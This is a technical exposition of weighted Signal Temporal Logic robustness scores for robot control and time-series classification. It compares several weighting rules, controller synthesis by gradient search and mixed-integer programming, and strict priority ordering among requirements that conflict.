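A later score lets the designer control this effect. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a family of weighted means with an exponent p and a smoothing constant c. With c = 0, a satisfied "and" has exactly the weighted geometric mean above, and a violated one scores

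−(p̄₁·v₁<sup>2p</sup> + p̄₂·v₂<sup>2p</sup> + …)<sup>1/(2p)</sup>

where vᵢ is the size of part i's violation, or 0 if the signal satisfies it. Setting p = ½ gives the averaged rule, and larger values of p bring the result closer to the worst violation. The single 1-metre violation in 50 steps scores −0.02 at p = ½, −0.14 at p = 1 and −0.68 at p = 5.

A similar side effect occurs when formulas are satisfied. For eventually<sub>[0,5]</sub>(S > 0), the averaged rule ranks (0,1,1,1,0,0) above (0,1,0,0,0,0), whereas the normalized rule ranks them equally. Mehdipour and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one if the designer wants the robot to stay at its goal. But "eventually" requires S > 0 at only one moment, and a designer who wants the robot to reach the goal and move on must express this through the weights or another requirement.

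### Equal weights do not give back the 2019 score

For a violated "and" and a satisfied "or", the weighted rule with equal weights equals the score it generalizes, because both versions take an arithmetic mean. The two differ for a satisfied "and" and a violated "or", because the weighted version drops the 1 that the older formula adds to each score.

| Scores of the two parts of an "and" | 2019 score | Averaged rule, equal weights |
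|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 and 1 | 0.581 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 and 1 | 0.421 | 0.1 |
| −0.2 and 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The 2019 score ranks a signal that barely meets one requirement (margins of 0.01 and 1) above one that meets both by 0.3, while the averaged rule ranks them the other way around. The weighted score (1 + r₁)<sup>p̄₁</sup>(1 + r₂)<sup>p̄₂</sup>… − 1 does reduce to the 2019 score and would also be sound, but p̄ᵢ would no longer be the percentage effect of a part's margin.

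The change also removes a jump. Under the 2019 score, if one part stays at 1 and the other falls towards 0, the total approaches 0.414, then drops to 0 when the second part reaches 0. The weighted geometric mean falls to 0 without a jump. Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification*, object that the older score is not continuous and therefore suits neural networks badly. The weighted version avoids this problem but has a milder one. Its slope with respect to part i is p̄ᵢ·r/rᵢ, which grows without limit as rᵢ approaches 0 while the other parts stay positive, so a method that follows the slope can take very large steps near the boundary.

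### The criticism by Yan and Julius

Yan and Julius (2021), in *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, first object to the normalized rule because a part with weight 0 can still decide the score. In their example, three parts of an "and" score 1, 3 and 3 with normalized weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the part with weight 0 sets the minimum. wSTL allows only positive weights, but the objection still holds because a weight close to 0 has practically the same effect.

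Yan and Julius state their second objection in two ways. The introduction to their paper claims that larger weights do not bring larger influence under the normalized rule, while a later section claims that a single time point still determines the score. The later claim is correct, but the earlier one is wrong by their own test, ordering of influence, which requires that when two parts have equal scores, a small change in the one with the larger weight changes the total more. The normalized rule passes because, when the scores are equal, the part with the larger weight sets the minimum and so has all the influence. The product rule fails the test when both parts are satisfied.

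Yan and Julius do not discuss the averaged rule, which resolves most of their complaint. A part with weight 0 would contribute a factor of r<sub>i</sub><sup>0</sup> = 1 to a satisfied "and", so it would have no effect. The one exception is when it is the only violated part, which would make the total 0 instead of positive.

### The network's score

Their replacement is a weighted average that leans towards the worst part. For an "and" with scores r₁, …, r<sub>N</sub> and weights w₁, …, w<sub>N</sub>,

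r = (w₁e₁r₁ + … + w<sub>N</sub>e<sub>N</sub>r<sub>N</sub>) / (w₁e₁ + … + w<sub>N</sub>e<sub>N</sub>),  with eᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/σ)

"Always" uses the same formula over time steps, and "or" and "eventually" follow from De Morgan's law. Each neuron of the network computes one such operator, and training adjusts the weights and the predicates.

The constant σ > 0 controls how strongly low scores dominate the average. Yan and Julius note that with equal weights and a very small σ, the result approaches the ordinary minimum. The same happens with unequal weights, because doubling a part's weight has the same effect on its share of the average as lowering its score by 0.69σ. As σ shrinks, the weights lose their effect on the score, so choosing σ to match STL closely also removes the preferences.

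Yan and Julius state that their formula satisfies three conditions:

- **A part with weight 0 has no influence.** This holds, since such a part vanishes from both sums.
- **Ordering of influence.** This holds when the two parts are the whole "and", as in their definition. At equal scores, the slope for each part is its normalized weight.
- **Monotonicity.** They describe this as the total rising with each part's score, but their formula for the condition adds the same amount to every part at once. The network's score meets the condition in that form, because adding d to every part adds d to the total.

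The network's score does not meet the third condition in its ordinary sense. With σ = 1, equal weights and scores of 0 and 1, the total is 0.269. Raising the second score to 3 lowers the total to 0.142, because the average now counts the second part so much less that its higher value does not make up the difference. In general, raising a part's score lowers the total whenever that part is more than σ above the total. A controller that follows this score could therefore reduce its margin on a requirement that it already meets comfortably.

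Soundness does not hold either. For "always" over two steps with scores of −0.1 and 1, equal weights and σ = 1, the total is 0.17, even though the signal violates the formula at the first step. When Yan and Julius analyze which weights they can remove, they include the case where an "always" has negative scores at some steps and a positive total.

Li and colleagues give an example for "eventually", using the same average with what amounts to σ = 1. The formula requires a signal to exceed 1 at some point in steps 1 to 4, where its margins are 0.1, 0, −1 and −2. The signal satisfies the formula with an unweighted score of 0.1, but the average is −0.202. A classifier that uses the average would misclassify the signal, and anyone who checked the signal against the learned formula by hand would get the opposite answer.

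Li and colleagues fix this by rescaling the scores before applying the exponential, so that the largest has size h. The function x·exp(βx), where β plays the role of 1/σ, never falls below −1/(eβ), so if h is large enough, the largest positive term outweighs all the negative ones together. In the example, h = 1 and β = 1 are enough, and the score becomes 0.073. Their "weights" are 0 or 1 and only mark which steps and parts belong to the formula. The argument also works for any positive weights, but the rescaling multiplies scores by weights, which brings back a weakness of the product rule. With β = h = 1, equal margins and weights of 4 and 2, the part with weight 2 would account for 58% of the average for a satisfied "and".

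### Other network versions

*Interpretable Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with Temporal Logic Neural Network* (2022) includes a soundness theorem for a different network. According to the proof sketch, soundness carries over from STL because the weights act on the scores of predicates or subformulas and not on the signals. That reason is insufficient, since the weights in Yan and Julius's network also act on scores. Soundness depends on whether the function that combines the scores keeps the right sign. Li and colleagues report that the bearing network uses the 2019 arithmetic-geometric mean, which does keep it, so the theorem may well hold for that reason.

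Yan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-symbolic Models for Interpretable Time Series Classification using Temporal Logic Description*, moved to truth degrees between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the boundary between violated and satisfied. Each predicate's margin passes through an S-shaped function that maps a margin of 0 to 0.5. If the parts have truth degrees pᵢ, the operators are

"and": β − Σ w̄ᵢ(1 − pᵢ)  and  "or": 1 − β + Σ w̄ᵢpᵢ

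where w̄ᵢ are normalized weights and β is a number that the network learns. The network cuts off results below 0 or above 1. The cut-off flattens the score, so the ordering condition becomes "at least as much influence" instead of "more".

At β = 1, where Yan, Ma and colleagues start training, both formulas equal the weighted mean Σ w̄ᵢpᵢ, so "and" means the same as "or". Two equally weighted parts with truth degrees of 0.4 and 0.9 give 0.65, which counts as satisfied although one part fails. The "and" is not sound at any other β either, because accepting truth degrees of 0.51 and 0.51 requires β to be at least 0.99, while rejecting 0.49 and 1 requires it to be below 0.755.

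| Rule | A part with weight near 0 drops out | At equal scores, a larger weight has more influence | Raising one part never lowers the total | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | no | not always | yes | yes |
| Normalized | no | yes | yes | in discrete time, with at least two parts |
| Averaged | yes, unless it is the only violated part | yes | yes | yes |
| Yan and Julius | yes | yes | no | no |
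| Yan, Ma and colleagues | yes | at least as much | yes | no |

The last column matters most for control, because a controller relies on a positive score to guarantee that the signal satisfies the formula. A classifier can use an unsound score to separate two groups of signals, but the formula a person reads off the network may not be the rule the network applies.

### Weights on time points

Each weight that "always" or "eventually" places on a step of its interval applies to a delay from the moment of evaluation, not to an absolute time. In always<sub>[0,7]</sub> eventually<sub>[0,3]</sub>(S > 0), the inner operator uses the same four weights each of the eight times the outer operator evaluates it. The outer operator has eight weights of its own, so the formula has 12 time weights for 32 pairs of steps.

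Mehdipour and colleagues use discounting to express a preference for early satisfaction. Their formula is eventually<sub>[0,3]</sub>(S ≥ 0), with weight γ<sup>t−1</sup> at step t for some γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, the four weights are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 3.75. The signal (0, 0, 0.5, 1) then scores

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) / 3.75 = 0.133

while (1, 0.5, 0, 0) scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 3.75 = 0.667. These two signals and (0, 1, 0, 0.5) reproduce the published scores, shown here, to within 0.002.

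| Signal at steps 0 to 3 | STL score | Averaged, no time weights | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.375 | 0.330 | 0.133 | 0.005 |
| (1, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.375 | 0.420 | 0.666 | 0.945 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.375 | 0.367 | 0.300 | 0.090 |

Neither unweighted score distinguishes the signals, but with any γ below 1 in the table, the weighted score ranks them by how early they rise. Using t instead of t − 1 as the exponent gives the same scores, because normalizing cancels the extra factor of γ. At γ = 0.5, a margin of 1 at one step contributes as much to the score as a margin of 2 at the next.

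The product rule can do this too. At γ = 0.5, it scores the three signals 0.25, 2 and 1, which puts them in the same order, because it handles a satisfied "eventually" as intended.

Strong discounting shrinks the scores of signals that satisfy the formula late. At γ = 0.1, the first signal satisfies the formula but scores 0.005. A controller that requires a score above 0.01 would reject it, which turns the soft preference for early satisfaction into a deadline.

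With "always", the same weights make early moments more important. If S violates always<sub>[0,3]</sub>(S ≥ 0) by 1 at a single step, the averaged score at γ = 0.5 is −0.533 for a violation at step 0 and −0.067 for one at step 3. A controller that cannot avoid the violation would postpone it. These weights suit tasks in which early conditions matter most, but they are a poor way to express a general dislike of delay.

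### How many weights a long horizon adds

With one weight per step, the number of weights depends on the sampling rate as well as the length of the task. A ten-second "eventually" needs 11 weights at one sample per second and 101 at ten samples per second.

Yan and colleagues learned a formula to distinguish outlines of flies from outlines of beetles. It has nine temporal operators over the interval [0,531], each with 532 weights, for a total of 4,788 time weights. Training concentrated most of the weight of one "always" operator on five steps, 477 to 481, and they interpreted that operator as a condition on those steps alone.

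Setting thousands of weights by hand is impractical, so a designer can draw them from a curve with a few parameters. Discounting needs one number, γ, for any horizon, so nine operators with separate discount rates would need nine numbers instead of 4,788. Li and colleagues use two numbers per operator, t₁ and t₂. Their curve rises in a straight line to 1 at t₁, stays there until t₂ and falls back to 0, with a slope the user sets beforehand. They add that independent weights may produce several separate windows for one operator, making the result hard to write as a formula.

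There are other ways to reduce the number. Yan and Julius prune weights and found that keeping the largest 8 of 16 time weights left their classifier's accuracy unchanged at 99.46%. Karagulle and colleagues introduce parametric weighted STL, in which the designer fixes some weights and the rest are parameters learned from data.

A curve limits what the designer can express. An exponential discount cannot favour two separate moments, such as the start and end of a shift, and Li and colleagues' curve allows only one window. But a curve defined in seconds still works at a different sampling rate. A discount of 0.5 per second becomes 0.5<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 0.933, per step at ten samples per second, while a list of 11 separate weights gives no values for the 90 new steps. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* replaces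 the list with a weighting density over continuous time. This density can exceed 1 on a short interval, which flips signs under the normalized rule. A weighted mean avoids this problem because it does not subtract the density from 1.

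## Computing a controller from a weighted specification

Once a designer has chosen weights and a rule for combining them, an engineer can search for the inputs that score best. Mehdipour and colleagues keep the form of the unweighted control problem and put r in place of ρ:

maximize r − λJ over the inputs, subject to the system's model and r > ε

As before, J is the control cost and λ converts it to units of score. The threshold ε ≥ 0 is the smallest acceptable score.

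Under the product rule, doubling the weights on the outermost operator doubles r for every signal, which has the same effect as halving both λ and ε. The ranking by r does not change, but the controller uses more energy to raise r. The normalized and averaged rules avoid this because dividing by the sum of the weights cancels any common factor.

### Following the slope of a smoothed score

One way to solve the problem is to improve a first guess step by step:

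1. Guess an input for every time step.
2. Use the model to compute the resulting signal.
3. Compute the weighted score from the predicates upwards.
4. Work out how much the score would change with a small change in each input.
5. Move every input a little in the direction that raises the score, and return to step 2.

Step 4 needs a score with useful slopes, so Mehdipour and colleagues replace the exact minimum and maximum with smooth substitutes from earlier work on unweighted STL:

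smooth min = −(1/β)·ln(e<sup>−βx₁</sup> + … + e<sup>−βx<sub>m</sub></sup>)

smooth max = (x₁e<sup>βx₁</sup> + … + x<sub>m</sub>e<sup>βx<sub>m</sub></sup>) / (e<sup>βx₁</sup> + … + e<sup>βx<sub>m</sub></sup>)

A larger β brings the smooth minimum and smooth maximum closer to the exact values. For scores of 0.2 and 0.3 with β = 10, the smooth minimum is 0.169 and the smooth maximum is 0.273. The smooth minimum has a slope of 0.73 with respect to the lower score and 0.27 with respect to the higher one, so the search can improve both scores.

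Neither substitute exceeds the exact value, so a positive smoothed score still guarantees that the signal satisfies the formula, but the score can be negative even when the signal satisfies it. For example, if a robot satisfies an "always" requirement over 20 steps with a margin of 0.25 at each step, the smooth minimum at β = 10 is 0.25 − ln(20)/10 ≈ −0.05, and a search that requires a positive score rejects the signal.

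The factor in the normalized rule jumps when a part's score changes sign, so Mehdipour and colleagues replace sign(x) with tanh(βx), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The factor stays positive, but the weighted score can fall as the part's score rises. For example, in an "always" over 20 equally weighted steps, again with β = 10, a step violated by 0.2 contributes −0.0132, while a step violated by 0.1 contributes −0.0157. The score therefore falls as a search starting at a violation of 0.2 approaches satisfaction, and the search can get stuck. This dip occurs whenever a normalized weight is below about 0.083, as it is with equal weights over 13 or more steps. Raising β narrows the dip but does not remove it.

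### The A-or-B navigation task

Mehdipour and colleagues test the method on a simulated vehicle with a position and a heading. It starts at (1,1), pointing diagonally up and to the right. Its two inputs set its speed and how sharply it turns, each between −2 and 2. The task has four parts:

- Visit region A or region B at some time from step 1 to step 10.
- Visit region C at some time from step 11 to step 20.
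- Always avoid the unsafe square, which covers 3 to 6 on both axes.
- Always stay inside the boundary, which covers 0 to 10 on both axes.

Region A covers 7 to 9 horizontally and 1 to 3 vertically, B is its mirror image, and C covers 7 to 9 on both axes. The cost J is half the sum of the squared inputs, with λ = 0.05 and β = 10. The optimizer uses sequential quadratic programming, which solves a series of simpler problems with quadratic objectives and linear constraints, and takes about 1.2 seconds on a laptop-class processor. The vehicle goes through A when the priorities are 2 for A and 1 for B, and through B when they are swapped.

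The example is an easy test of the weights because the map is symmetric about the diagonal. Every route through A has a mirror image through B with the same margins and cost, so the weights only have to break a tie.

On an asymmetrical map, the priorities on A and B would have to outweigh a difference in J, and under the normalized rule their effect is small. If each region is treated as one predicate, a vehicle passing through the exact centre of A has a margin of 1. The "or" multiplies this by 2/3, the ten-step "eventually" by 1/10 and the outer "and" by 3/4, which gives 0.05. The centre of B gives 0.025. At λ = 0.05, this difference of 0.025 offsets a difference of 0.5 in J. Reaching A and then C in 20 steps needs a path at least 10.3 units long, for which J is at least 2.6. If J were about a fifth lower for the route through B, the controller would choose that route despite the two-to-one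 preference for A. Even an extreme ratio of priorities could not offset a difference of more than 1.5 in J, so lowering λ would be more effective.

### A mixed-integer program with fixed weights

A gradient search can stop at a solution that is only locally best, or fail to find one that exists. For linear systems, a MILP solver avoids both problems but scales less well. Cardona Calderon (2025), in *Formal Methods for Multi-Robot Systems*, presents an encoding from his 2023 work with Disha Kamale and Cristian-Ioan Vasile, and a more compact later one. The objective there is to minimize J − λr, so a larger λ favours the score, whereas in the problem above a larger λ favours low cost.

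The encoding has two variables for each part of the formula at each time: z, which is 1 if the part counts as true, and r, its weighted score. For a predicate with value h, the constraints are

r ≤ h + M(1 − z)  and  r ≥ h − M·z

where M is a number larger than any value the signals can produce. When z = 1, the score cannot exceed h. When z = 0, r can exceed h, but the other constraints keep such a part from counting towards the result.

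A weighted "and" of N parts has a fixed factor cᵢ for each part:

- r ≤ cᵢ·rᵢ for every part
- z ≤ zᵢ for every part
- z ≥ z₁ + … + z<sub>N</sub> − (N − 1)

The score constraints only set upper bounds on r. Since the objective rewards a higher r, the solver raises it to the lowest bound, which is the weighted minimum. In the corridor between the person and the shelf, the two bounds under the normalized rule are equal at the division worked out earlier, where r = 0.2.

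A maximum is harder, because r must stay below only one of the ceilings. A weighted "or" therefore has an extra variable yᵢ for each part, equal to 0 or 1, which selects the part that sets the score:

- r ≤ cᵢ·rᵢ + M(1 − yᵢ) for every part
- yᵢ ≤ zᵢ for every part
- y₁ + … + y<sub>N</sub> ≥ z
- z ≥ zᵢ for every part, and z ≤ z₁ + … + z<sub>N</sub>

In the earlier example with two charging stations, A has priority 10 and B has priority 1. Suppose a plan reaches A with a margin of 0.5 metres and misses B by 0.8 metres. The solver can select only A, because B is false, so the score is 10/11 × 0.5 = 0.45. The term M(1 − y) relaxes B's upper bound so that it does not limit the score.

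"Always" and "eventually" use the same constraints with time steps in place of parts. For the whole formula, the program requires z = 1 and r ≥ 0.

These constraints are linear because each cᵢ is a known number. If the weights were unknown, cᵢ·rᵢ would multiply two variables, so learning weights requires a different program. The normalized rule is harder to encode because its factor depends on whether a part is satisfied. Cardona Calderon first moves every "not" down to the predicates, then uses only the factors for satisfied parts. This is exact for any signal that satisfies the formula. An unsatisfied alternative in an "or" gets the wrong factor, but its score stays negative, so it cannot be the maximum. If no signal satisfies the formula, the program has no solution, and the engineer needs a method for partial satisfaction.

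### Fewer variables and solving times

The more compact encoding lets all parts of an "and" share its truth variable, because they must all be true when it is. It needs new variables only where there is a choice, at "or", "eventually" and "until". For a small weighted formula with three predicates, Cardona Calderon counts 6 variables instead of 10 and 11 constraints instead of 16. But the compact encoding can use more whole-number variables than the standard one. For the unweighted formula "eventually<sub>[0,1]</sub> μ₁ or eventually<sub>[0,1]</sub> μ₂", it uses 6 instead of 4.

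When the printed algorithm passes the score of an "and" to its parts, it multiplies by cᵢ, but it should divide, because r ≤ cᵢ·rᵢ means that part i must score at least r/cᵢ. With multiplication, the robot in the corridor would leave 0.3 metres for the person and 0.6 for the shelf, which reverses the preference. The error doesn't show up in the correctness proof because the proof's step for "and" ends in the unweighted minimum.

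In the experiments, the tool PyTeLo parses a formula into a tree and translates the tree into a MILP, which the commercial solver Gurobi solves. Cardona Calderon averaged 15 runs per setting on a 20-core computer, with formulas of up to 200 parts and horizons of up to 400 steps. The compact encoding was faster than the standard one for both STL and wSTL. Weighted formulas generally took longer than unweighted ones, because tracking the weighted score adds constraints. The standard encoding took about as long with random weights as with all weights equal to 1. Mehdipour and colleagues, by contrast, state that weights add no computing time to the gradient method.

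### How solutions respond to a change in weights

In another example from Cardona Calderon, a state variable y can range from −9 to 9 and must be either at least 2 or at most −4 at steps 9 and 10. The largest possible margins are 7 for the upper option and 5 for the lower, so the unweighted controller chooses the upper one. With priorities of 0.2 for the upper option and 4 for the lower, the controller chooses the lower option despite its smaller margin. The lower option's priority is 20 times the other, but if only the score counts, any ratio above 7/5 = 1.4 is enough, because the "always" in each option scales both margins equally.

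Cardona Calderon also varies a single weight in a problem where a robot must reach a goal region while avoiding three obstacles. One obstacle's weight takes 20 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, while the other weights stay at 0.5. As the weight rises past 0.5, the path moves away from that obstacle and closer to the other two, as a designer would expect of the normalized rule.

The path can also change abruptly. The largest horizontal shift between neighbouring solutions occurs near a weight of 0.5, where the robot starts passing the second obstacle on the other side. The best score for each route around the obstacles changes smoothly with the weights, but when two routes tie for the best score, a tiny further change moves the best plan from one to the other. A designer who fine-tunes a weight near such a tie cannot expect small adjustments to change the path only slightly, and should check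 which route the controller chooses on either side of the value.

### Moving a robot arm by trial and error

Wang, He and colleagues (2022) applied the normalized rule to a different language, truncated linear temporal logic, in *Temporal Logic Guided Motion Primitives for Complex Manipulation Tasks with User Preferences*. This language describes finite motions without explicit deadlines, which suits tasks where only the order of steps matters. They put weights only on "and" and "or".

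The robot's path comes from a motion primitive, a set of equations that always leads to the goal and whose shape depends on adjustable numbers, here 10 for each of two dimensions. Each update of the search works as follows:

1. Draw 20 sets of these numbers at random around the current ones.
2. Compute the path that each set produces, and its cost.
3. Replace the current numbers with an average of the 20 sets, in which sets with lower costs count more.
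4. Adjust the spread of the random draws in the same way, and repeat until the cost settles.

This method needs no gradients, so the score could be any function of the path. Wang and colleagues repeated the choice between A and B in simulation, first with priorities of 2 and 1, then with the priorities reversed. The path went through the preferred region both times, and learning took 7.97 and 8.04 seconds.

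They then used a real robot arm to carry a chemical reagent to a rack. The shorter path, through region A, crossed a space where people work, and the longer one, through B, avoided it. With a larger weight on B, the arm took the longer path. But the weight favours visiting B, and the formula doesn't require the arm to stay out of the workspace, so a path that visited B and also crossed the workspace would score just as well on that part of the task.

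The weights affect the search only while the "or" is violated. The cost is minus the smoothed score when that score is negative and 0 otherwise, so any path that satisfies the task has a cost of 0, whichever region it visits. Wang and colleagues say that they look for a satisfactory path, not the one with the highest score. With priorities of 2 and 1, the normalized rule divides a miss of A by 3 and multiplies a miss of B by 2/3, which draws the search towards A unless A is more than twice as far away as B. This made the preferred region the likely result in these examples, but a random draw that satisfied the task through the other region would also have had a cost of 0.

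### What a weighted score guarantees

An unweighted score has a physical meaning that a weighted score lacks. Suppose each predicate's value changes by at most one unit when the signal moves by one unit, as with x − 8. A minimum or maximum never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. So if ρ = 0.5 metres, any disturbance that shifts the signal by less than 0.5 metres at every step leaves the formula satisfied.

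Under the product rule, the corridor robot leaves 0.3 metres for the person and 0.6 for the shelf, and its weighted score is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Someone who read this score as metres would overestimate the disturbance the robot can tolerate by a factor of four. Multiplying both weights by 10 would raise the score to 12 without changing the robot's position.

The weighted score does, however, give a lower bound on ρ. The bound depends on the base weights: the base weight of a predicate at one time is the product of all the weights on the path from the top of the formula down to it. Let b<sub>max</sub> be the largest of these. If r > 0 under the product rule, then

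ρ ≥ r / b<sub>max</sub>

The argument has four steps, after moving every "not" down to the predicates:

1. A positive weight can move inside a minimum or maximum, since w·min(a, b) = min(wa, wb). Moving all the weights down multiplies each predicate's value h by its base weight b and leaves the minima and maxima unweighted.
2. At every "or" and "eventually", keep only the part that sets the maximum. At every "and" and "always", keep all the parts. The smallest value b·h among the predicates that remain is r.
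3. Each remaining predicate therefore has b·h ≥ r, so h ≥ r/b ≥ r/b<sub>max</sub>.
4. These predicates are enough to satisfy the formula, so ρ is at least the smallest of their values of h.

The same argument with ρ and r exchanged gives an upper bound, ρ ≤ r/b<sub>min</sub>, where b<sub>min</sub> is the smallest base weight. In the corridor, the lower bound is 1.2/4 = 0.3 metres, which equals ρ. In the earlier four-step example with a weighted score of 6, the largest base weight is 3 × 2 = 6, so the lower bound on ρ is 6/6 = 1, while the true ρ is 2.

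The other rules behave differently:

- **Normalized rule.** In discrete time, every factor for a satisfied part is below 1, so a positive r never exceeds ρ. Requiring r > ε therefore guarantees ρ > ε, but it can demand far more than that. In the navigation task, the best possible score through A is 0.05, so ε = 0.1 would leave no solution, even though the vehicle can pass through A with a margin of 1.
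- **Averaged rule.** A high score guarantees almost nothing about the smallest margin. If an "always" over 50 equally weighted steps scores 1 at 49 of them and 10<sup>−15</sup> at the other, its total is still 0.5.

Engineers should therefore report both the weighted score r, which measures how well a plan matches the stated preferences, and the unweighted score ρ, which measures how much disturbance the plan tolerates. Computing ρ for a finished plan takes one more pass through the formula with all weights set to 1.

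Cardona Calderon notes that a formula satisfied at every sample may still be violated between samples, and suggests a lower bound on the score as one remedy. The bound should apply to the unweighted score ρ, because it has to be compared with a distance. A robot that moves at most 2 metres per step is never more than 1 metre from its nearest sampled position, so keeping ρ above 1 metre ensures it cannot touch an obstacle between samples.

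An engineer can add this as a constraint in the MILP by tracking a second score with every factor equal to 1, while still maximizing r. If the corridor robot must also keep ρ at 0.4 metres or more, the normalized rule gives the person 0.5 metres and the shelf 0.4, instead of 0.6 and 0.3, and r falls from 0.2 to 0.167.

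## Requirements that cannot all be met

When no signal can meet every requirement, an engineer can still maximize the weighted score without requiring it to be positive. Every plan then has a negative score, and the weights help determine which requirement the controller breaks.

### The blocked road

Mehdipour and colleagues describe a car on a two-lane road that must reach a green area within seven steps, always avoid a blocked area and always stay in its lane. The blocked area lies across that lane, so no path meets all three requirements. One path goes through the blocked area, and another leaves the lane to go around it.

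Each path violates one requirement, with an averaged score of −2/8, as would happen if the car broke that requirement by 1 at two of the eight steps from 0 to 7. The averaged rule multiplies this score by the violated requirement's normalized weight and adds nothing for the other two requirements. If avoiding the blocked area has weight 2 and the other requirements have weight 1, driving through scores ½ × (−2/8) = −0.125 and going around scores ¼ × (−2/8) = −0.0625, so the car goes around. With equal weights the two paths tie because the violations are the same size, so any extra weight on avoiding the blocked area makes the car go around.

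A slightly different road would need different weights. If going around took four steps outside the lane, the lane requirement would score −4/8, and the blocked area would need more than twice the lane's weight. The car could also stop in front of the blocked area and never reach its goal, an option that Mehdipour and colleagues do not discuss. If every predicate scores either 1 or −1, a car that never arrives gets −1 for the goal requirement, against −2/8 for leaving the lane. Stopping then scores higher than going around if the lane's weight is more than four times the goal's. For example, with weights of 1 for the goal, 6 for the lane and 10 for the blocked area, the car stops in front of the blocked area.

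### Weights as exchange rates

If two requirements have normalized weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a controller that maximizes the score may violate the more important one. A plan that violates it by 0.2 scores 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16, and a plan that violates the other by 1 scores 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2, so the controller picks the first. The normalized and averaged rules give the same result here, because each plan violates only one requirement.

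The weights set an exchange rate, so one unit of violation of the important requirement counts as much as four units of the minor one. Designers sometimes want this. With the penalties that Lahijanian and colleagues use, 1 per carpet and 10 for missing the slippers, a robot would give up on the slippers rather than cross eleven carpets. That seems reasonable for carpets, but it would not be if the robot were weighing collisions with people against delays.

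Under strict priority, no gain on a lower-priority requirement can make up for a loss on a higher-priority one. The controller compares two plans on the most important requirement first and moves to the next only if the plans tie. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

### How large the ratio must be

Weights can reproduce a strict order under two conditions. The violation of each requirement must have an upper limit V, and there must be a smallest difference δ that counts, so that violations come in steps of δ. With two requirements, the smallest loss on the important one costs w₁δ and the largest loss on the minor one costs w₂V. The order is strict if w₁δ > w₂V, that is, if

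w₁/w₂ > V/δ

In the example, V = 1 and δ = 0.2, so the ratio of the weights must be above 5. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have a ratio of only 4. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the plan that violates the important requirement scores −0.18 and the other plan scores −0.1, so the controller chooses the plan that meets the important requirement.

With more requirements, a loss on one of them must outweigh the largest possible losses on all the lower ones together. Let each weight be q times the next, so that a requirement with k others below it has weight q<sup>k</sup>. If the score adds up the weighted violations, as the averaged rule does, the condition is

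δ·q<sup>k</sup> > V·(q<sup>k−1</sup> + … + q + 1) = V·(q<sup>k</sup> − 1)/(q − 1)

Choosing q = 1 + V/δ turns the right-hand side into δ·(q<sup>k</sup> − 1), which is always smaller than the left. For V = 1 and δ = 0.2, q is 6. Each violation then works like a digit from 0 to 5, and the total cost is a number in base 6 whose first digit is the violation of the most important requirement.

These weights grow quickly. Ten requirements with q = 6 need a top weight of 6<sup>9</sup>, about 10 million. Averaging over time makes the weights much larger. If each requirement is an "always" over 50 steps, a violation of 0.2 at a single step lowers its average by only 0.004, so q must be 251 and the top weight is about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so the violations of the lowest requirements would disappear in rounding.

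Rules that end by taking a minimum have another problem, which no ratio of weights solves. Suppose the normalized rule uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and two plans both violate the important requirement by 0.2. The first plan violates the minor requirement by 0.1 and the second violates it by 1. Both plans score −0.18, although a strict priority order would prefer the first.

If violations of the important requirement can be arbitrarily small, no finite ratio of weights guarantees its priority. With a ratio of 1,000, the controller will accept any violation of the important requirement below 0.001 to avoid a violation of 1 on the minor one. If the minor violation has no upper limit, it can always grow large enough to outweigh a fixed violation of the important requirement.

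More complicated formulas fail too. Suppose a function f gave every pair of violations (a, b) a number that followed the strict order, where a belongs to the important requirement and both violations lie between 0 and 1. For each a, f(a, 0) must be below f(a, 1), which leaves an interval between them. The interval for a larger a must lie entirely higher, so no two intervals overlap, and each contains a rational number that no other interval contains. The rational numbers can be listed one after another, so the values of a could be too. But a can be any real number between 0 and 1, and those cannot all be listed, so no such f exists.

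*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) cites this general result and lists exceptions, including linear problems and requirements that are either true or false. In a linear problem with a bounded solution, the solver needs to compare only finitely many corner points, so a smallest difference exists.

### Strict order and its own difficulties

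Without using weights, an engineer can compute a plan that follows a strict priority order among requirements. The usual method minimizes the violation of the most important requirement, then minimizes the violation of the next while holding the first at its minimum, and so on down the list. It needs one optimization per requirement, each with more constraints than the last.

Strict order can also give results that few designers want. Halder and colleagues compare two plans with violations of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where the first number in each pair is for the more important requirement. The first plan wins because its violation of that requirement is 0.001 smaller, and its far larger violation of the other requirement is not considered.

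To fix this, they sort violations into bands before comparing them. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h may be practically the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much more serious. Because the band numbers are bounded integers, weights can reproduce the strict priority order exactly. In their running example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle and must, in order of priority, avoid collisions, make progress and stay in its lane. Collisions have bands 0 and 1, progress has bands 0 to 6 and lane keeping has bands 0 to 3. They combine the band numbers by shifting bits, with one bit for collisions, three for progress and two for lane keeping, which is equivalent to weights of 32, 4 and 1.

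| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtakes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Makes the most progress but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Keeps to the lane but makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

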